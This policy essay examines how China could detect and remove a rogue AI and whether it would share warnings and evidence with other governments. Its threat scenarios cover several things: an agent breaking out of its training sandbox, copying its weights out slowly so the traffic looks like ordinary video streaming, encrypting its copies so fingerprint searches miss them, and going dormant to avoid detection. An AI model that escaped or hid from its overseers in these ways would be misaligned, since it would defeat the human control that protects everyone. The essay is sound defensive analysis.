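China has one advantage in preventing a rogue AI from spreading. People must give their real names to open phone, internet and payment accounts, so a rogue AI would need stolen identities or human helpers to rent servers. But China's laboratories also publish some of the world's best models for anyone to download. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's forum that Xi's speech showed China was not ready to stop doing this. If the rogue AI were based on an open-weight model, investigators could delete its running copies and its memory, but anyone could still download the original model and repeat the mistake that let it go rogue.

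### A copy in a provincial data centre

Suppose a city government in western China owns a data centre with 2,000 older Ascend chips. A rogue AI breaks in and starts using sixteen of them, less than 1% of the total, on two servers that have no regular customer. The extra electricity, about 35 kilowatts, would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation in the bill.

The data centre would probably first notice something wrong when an engineer found the servers busy or a company complained about suspicious traffic. The engineer would naturally suspect a human hacker or an employee mining cryptocurrency. Wiping and reinstalling the two servers would remove this copy of the AI, but it would also destroy evidence that might lead to other copies. Because the problem would appear to be solved, the data centre might never report it.

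The second AI escape at OpenAI in 2026 shows how quickly a well-prepared company can respond. On 20 September, an agent found a flaw in its isolated training environment and reached an outside chatbot. According to 科技日报's *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026), monitoring software raised the highest-level alarm within 12 minutes, and people began reviewing it three minutes later and ended the training run after two and a half hours. OpenAI was watching its own system and knew which run to stop, advantages the city's engineers would not have.

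Even OpenAI's pace might be too slow to prevent a copy. One terabyte of weights takes about 2.2 hours to transfer at one gigabit a second, and about 13 minutes at ten gigabits. If the operator took the full four hours that the reporting rule allows, an AI with the faster connection could send out 18 copies, provided it had somewhere to store them. An AI could instead spread the transfer abroad over a month, at about three megabits a second, which is roughly the traffic of one person watching videos.

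If the operator does report the servers and the provincial regulator recognises a possible rogue AI, investigators would have to decide how soon to disconnect it. Disconnecting it at once stops this copy from spreading but may alert other copies that were in contact with it. Watching it for a few days might reveal the rest of the AI's network, but the AI might notice and move. When investigators do act, they should cut the network connection before the power, because a running machine may hold encryption keys and records of recent activity that disappear when it is switched off.

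After disconnecting the servers, the investigators would trace outgoing connections, payments and stolen accounts. Real-name records and state control of the telecom companies would help greatly inside China. The Ministry of State Security could probably order every cloud company to search for files that matched the AI's weights, though a simple search would miss copies that the AI had encrypted or altered. Other copies might be abroad, where Chinese orders have no legal force.

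The investigators could replace the disks in the two servers, reinstall everything from trusted sources, and confirm within days that both were clean. They could only gradually become more confident that no other copy existed in China. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose they began with even odds that there was one. If an active copy had a 30% chance of being detected each month, six months without a detection would reduce the probability to about 11%. If a dormant copy had only a 5% chance each month, the probability would still be about 42%. A long silence is therefore much weaker evidence against an AI that can stay dormant.

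### What would separate will from ability

If a rogue AI ran in China for months, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Beijing had been unable to find it or unwilling to stop it. The most useful evidence would be how long it took to identify the AI after the first suspicious sign, and how long it then took to disconnect it. Slow identification would point to weak detection or local concealment, while slow disconnection would suggest that somebody wanted to keep the system running.

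Officials could run a realistic drill by hiding a harmless program that behaves like a rogue AI in a dozen data centres without warning the operators, then recording how many found it, how long they took and whether they reported it. Some of the sites should be small, underused or politically important to a local leader. Zhang and colleagues recommend regular tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an emergency. Those would test whether agencies can work together, but not whether they would detect a rogue AI, because the participants already know there is one to look for.

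A real incident would be more convincing if China published a timeline as detailed as OpenAI's. After an AI first escaped from OpenAI in July, Xinhua's *从一次“救场”看AI安全治理之道* (2026) argued that developers should build early warning and emergency response into the whole process of AI development. An account of how a Chinese laboratory detected and responded to the escape of its own AI, including the mistakes it made, would show that the authorities tolerate honest reporting.

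The planned AI law is the best opportunity to fix the weaknesses in the current rules. It could require data centres to keep a register of their accelerators, look for self-copying systems and report an unexplained AI even when it has done no damage. Protecting engineers and local officials who report promptly would address their fear of punishment. The law could also settle who takes custody of a captured system's weights, who may run them and when they must be destroyed. If the law covers only content, registration and consumer protection, China's ability to stop a rogue AI will still depend mostly on someone happening to notice it.

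## Whether China would warn and help other governments

China would probably warn other governments about a rogue AI that also threatened China, especially if the AI had escaped from an American company and the warning would not embarrass Beijing. It is much less likely to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres or to put serious pressure on Russia. Its reluctance to apply pressure matters because Chinese shutdown orders have no force in a country that shelters the AI, and pressure on that country's government may be the only useful help China can give.

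### Four kinds of help

"Cooperation" could mean any of four things. China could tell another government that an incident had happened. It could share technical evidence, such as the network addresses the AI had used, the accounts used to pay for its servers, and a digital fingerprint of its weights (a short code that identifies exact copies of a file). It could let outsiders confirm that the AI was gone from Chinese computers. Or it could press a partner such as Russia or Iran to search its own data centres.

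A government might give a warning but refuse any other help, because a warning takes one phone call and reveals only that something went wrong. Network records useful to an American investigator would also reveal which Chinese systems had failed and how closely the security services watch traffic. Inspectors would learn still more, and the building they inspected might be one the army uses. Pressing Russia would reveal few secrets, but it would strain relations with a neighbour whose support Beijing wants against Washington.

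A warning alone is also the least useful to everyone else, because foreign governments could be more alert but wouldn't know what to look for. With a fingerprint, a cloud company in Malaysia could start searching its disks the same day.

### The case for expecting help

China would protect itself by warning and helping other governments, because a rogue AI running in Russia could attack a bank in Shanghai as easily as one in New York. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state that accidentally loses control of its AI endangers every other state. They also think countries share an interest in keeping AI chips away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, as countries once did with uranium. Among other measures, they propose monitoring chip shipments, keeping inventories of chips and building location features into them.

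The argument is convincing about the danger but less so about which countries should be denied chips. The United States treats Iran as a pariah, but China buys Iranian oil. Russia is not small, and China does not regard it as a pariah. China might also agree that somebody should make Russia shut down an AI, but prefer that the United States spend the money and take the blame.

The same paper also suggests a reason for a government to keep quiet. If states sabotage rival AI projects that frighten them, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, a government that admitted losing control of an AI might invite an attack on its data centres. Beijing would have less to fear from giving a warning if the AI were American, or if it had already attacked targets in several countries and secrecy no longer protected anyone.

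### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the current round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were uncertain how promising the channels announced there were. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposed notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

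Trump then seemed to rule out anything more ambitious. On 24 September he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The next day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the leaders had finished their Washington summit without a formal AI agreement.

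Late that night the White House published a fact sheet committing the United States and China to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both commitments on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical. In the American text, the next exchange is due "by" November, and in the Chinese text it is due "in" November.

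| Date in 2026 | Subject | Form | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–26 September | Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Written statements by both governments | Next exchange due in November; no known public account of it |
| 25–26 September | Channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments | No known public rules for its use |
| 26 September | Memorandum on military crisis communications | Chinese statement that both sides agreed to sign it | Terms not public |
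| 19 November | Action plan for "strategic stability" between the countries | Chinese statement that both sides agreed to draw it up | Not specific to AI |
| 19 November | "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Press report | No details |
| 20 November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's remarks on television | No explanation of how it would work |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Nothing in the published commitments requires either government to report an incident, sets a deadline for doing so, or mentions inspections or AI in third countries. At most, the channel provides a way to give warnings and share evidence.

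The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not record that Trump accepted this. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails but does not specify any.

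Bessent made the most concrete claim about Shenzhen, telling CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the Chinese account contains no such agreement and that neither side has explained how it would work. Requiring commanders to approve attacks would do little about a rogue AI, because the rule would bind armed forces and a rogue AI has no commander.

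Neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor AsiaOne's report on Bessent's interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions the September dialogue or the incident channel. The November exchange may have taken place privately, and officials may already be using the channel, but outsiders can't tell. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

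### Why Beijing might hold back

The United States and China are still competing hard over AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Before the May summit, the White House had alleged in a memo that Chinese organisations were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

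Some in China also suspect American motives. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was winning, particularly after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. A Chinese official who believed this could easily see an American request for technical evidence as an attempt to find out how good Chinese AI was.

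Some Americans recommend the US-China AI talks because of what Washington can learn from them. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that the talks give valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may help persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also confirms what a Chinese security official would fear. Reciprocal disclosure might help, because each side would then learn something about the other's failures.

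China might also suspect that an American claim about a rogue AI was a pretext. If the United States said that a rogue AI was hiding in a Russian military data centre, Russia would suspect the Americans of wanting an excuse to look inside the building or bomb it. The United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq with claims about weapons that turned out not to exist, and China and Russia had both opposed that war.

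Evidence that China could check for itself would help more than assurances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials gave an American warning a 20% chance of being true. If Washington then provided records that it would have in 90% of real cases but could also produce in 30% of false ones, the probability would rise to about 43%. If Chinese engineers then found matching traffic in their own networks, which they would see in 80% of real cases and 5% of false ones, it would rise to about 92%. If they found none, it would fall to about 14%, below the original 20%. A real rogue AI that stayed off Chinese networks could therefore make the American warning look false, and Beijing would be unlikely to confront Moscow over a warning it doubted.

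### Why confirming removal is so difficult

Even a willing Chinese government could not prove that it had deleted a rogue AI. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Complete logs of every copy would not be enough, because someone might recover the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, such as its power use. The organisation that owns the machines could do this much more easily than an outsider. If surveillance starts only after a model becomes known, someone may already have copied it.

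Barnett suggests, as a last resort for monitoring AI chips, switching them off or disconnecting them and letting a rival's inspectors verify that they have no power. Inspectors could do this for sixteen accelerators in a known rack, but they could not show that nobody had taken a disk out of the building the day before.

Admitting inspectors would expose a sensitive site, and China might still be accused of keeping a copy of the AI, which weakens its incentive to let them in. The United States would have the same problem if China asked to inspect an American laboratory. Both governments could settle for proof that particular machines were off and continued monitoring of places where the AI might run again, but they would have to accept some uncertainty.

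Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for intrusive inspections between rivals, since the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. But missiles are large and countable, and inspectors can confirm that one has been destroyed by watching workers cut it up.

### How China behaved in four earlier cases

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets over the internet for commercial gain. They also promised timely answers to requests for help with malicious cyber activity and set up a hotline for disputes over those requests. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen by about 90% in two years, though the decline began before the agreement. In late 2018, a senior official at the US National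 Security Agency said China was violating the agreement.

The agreement suggests that Beijing will make and partly keep a narrow promise when refusing would have consequences, since Washington had been preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. It also shows that such a promise can fail within a few years as relations worsen. A rogue AI incident would differ from the 2015 case in two ways. In 2015 China had to give up something that benefited its own companies, whereas a rogue AI would benefit nobody in Beijing unless officials hoped to capture it. American companies could also see whether the break-ins had stopped, but they would not be able to see an incident inside China that Beijing had failed to report.

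**Scam compounds in Myanmar.** By 2023, criminal gangs in northern Myanmar were holding trafficked workers in guarded compounds and forcing them to defraud people online, including many in China. China pressed Myanmar's military government and local armed groups to act. It issued arrest warrants for members of the families that ran the compounds and appears to have tolerated a rebel offensive against their territory that October. Myanmar's authorities and armed groups handed more than 40,000 suspects over to China that year, and the best-known compounds near the Chinese border closed.

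This is the best evidence that China can make a partner act within the partner's own territory. But those gangs had robbed Chinese citizens, and China put less pressure on partners where gangs mostly robbed people from other countries. Compounds near the Thai border kept operating, and a US congressional commission concluded in 2025 that the selective crackdown had encouraged gangs to target Americans. When Thailand cut electricity and internet connections to some of these areas in February 2025, compounds switched to generators and satellite links.

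Myanmar's border militias depend on Chinese trade, electricity and goodwill far more than Russia does. Beijing could threaten a warlord with arrest but can't do the same to the head of Sberbank. Scam compounds are also large, and escaped workers can describe them. But the compounds made local commanders a great deal of money, and a host government might need much less persuasion to give up a rogue AI that earned it nothing.

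International health rules require governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency. The WHO learned of the COVID-19 outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission. It asked the Chinese government about the outbreak the next day and received information on 3 January. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

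The technical evidence came out faster, partly because a scientist did not wait for permission. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had sequenced the virus by 5 January and released the sequence on 11 January. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. The American company Moderna used the sequence to settle on its vaccine design within two days of its release. Outside investigators had the least success. A WHO team that visited Wuhan in early 2021 could not get raw data on the first known patients, and in July China rejected the WHO's plan for a second investigation.

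China therefore gave a late warning, shared valuable evidence and resisted inspection, and it might respond in roughly the same way to a rogue AI that began in China. The comparison is weaker for an AI that escaped from a foreign company, because Chinese officials would have no failure of their own to hide. Other countries could also detect the virus once people there fell ill, whereas a rogue AI might stay hidden, so other governments could not count on discovering it without Beijing's help. An AI can also copy itself abroad in minutes, so a three-day delay could be much more damaging than it was for a virus that travelled with people.

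China voted for increasingly severe UN sanctions on North Korea in 2016 and 2017, after North Korean nuclear and missile tests. North Korea kept its weapons, even though China enforced some of the sanctions seriously for a time. Chinese customs figures show imports from North Korea falling by nearly 90% in 2018. UN investigators later documented smuggling of North Korean coal through Chinese waters. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate while China abstained.

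A White House summary of the May 2026 summit still described the denuclearisation of North Korea as a "shared goal", according to Commersant. Sharing a goal evidently does not guarantee that China will press for it. China might press harder over a rogue AI than it did over nuclear weapons, because it fears that severe sanctions could bring down the North Korean government, whereas shutting down one AI would threaten no regime. But Russia is much harder to pressure than North Korea, which relies on China for nearly all its trade and still did not give way.

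China's recent treatment of Iran is similar. China and the United States both said in September that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Yet when Washington sanctioned Chinese refineries earlier in the year for buying Iranian oil, Beijing ordered companies not to comply with the sanctions. Beijing may ask Tehran to do something without agreeing to punish it for refusing. A quiet Chinese request to switch off one rack would be more likely to work than a public American demand backed by sanctions, because Iranian officials could comply without appearing to surrender.

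### What failure would cost

If no government could reach a rogue AI through the country hosting it, the remaining options would be very poor. A 2025 RAND study by Michael Vermeer, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined several ways to attack a rogue AI that had spread around the world and found none reliable.

One option was to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics below with an electromagnetic pulse. This would require many explosions, its effect on computers would be uncertain, and it could destroy power grids that billions of people depend on. Barnett adds that some data centres have shielding and might survive. Shutting down the global internet would be hard because no single organisation controls it, and the shutdown would cut off essential services everywhere. Specialised AI that hunted the rogue one might do less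 immediate damage, but no proven version exists, and it could itself become difficult to control.

These drawbacks make even unreliable Chinese help valuable. If the AI were in a known building in Minsk or Tehran, the host could disconnect it with almost no collateral damage. Barnett warns that a war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy infeasible. If an AI escaped during such a war, both governments might want to shut it down but have no safe way to tell each other where it was.

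### Signs that the incident channel works

Either government could soon provide the first evidence by confirming that the November exchange took place, naming the office that answers at each end of the channel, and publishing a definition of an incident. The definition should cover an AI that copies itself without authorisation, even if it has done no damage. If officials limit the channel to attacks that threaten national security, a quiet rogue AI might not qualify until it was too late.

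Regular tests of the AI channel would show whether somebody answers. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, traditionally exchanged test messages every hour. China's military lines have been less dependable. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The AI channel should have technical staff who can exchange fingerprints and network addresses at any hour without waiting for ministers.

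The channel also needs to keep working during disputes. China suspended a working group on cybersecurity in 2014 after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and it suspended arms control talks in 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. If messages about AI incidents continued through the next dispute over chips or Taiwan, that would be better evidence of the channel's reliability than another friendly summit statement.

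A message that embarrassed its sender would be even more convincing. For example, Washington could report an AI's escape from an American laboratory before journalists learned of it, or Beijing could admit that a Chinese model had copied itself to servers abroad. Governments might have good reasons to keep such messages secret, so public silence would not prove that the channel had failed. Companies might provide indirect evidence by reporting that they had received fingerprints from the other country and found matching files.

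No agreement so far tests whether China is willing to press its partners. The two governments could start with an easy case by jointly warning a country friendly to both about a suspicious server and recording how long that country took to disconnect it. A much harder test would be for China to ask Russia to search one of Russia's own data centres, and for Russia to do so.
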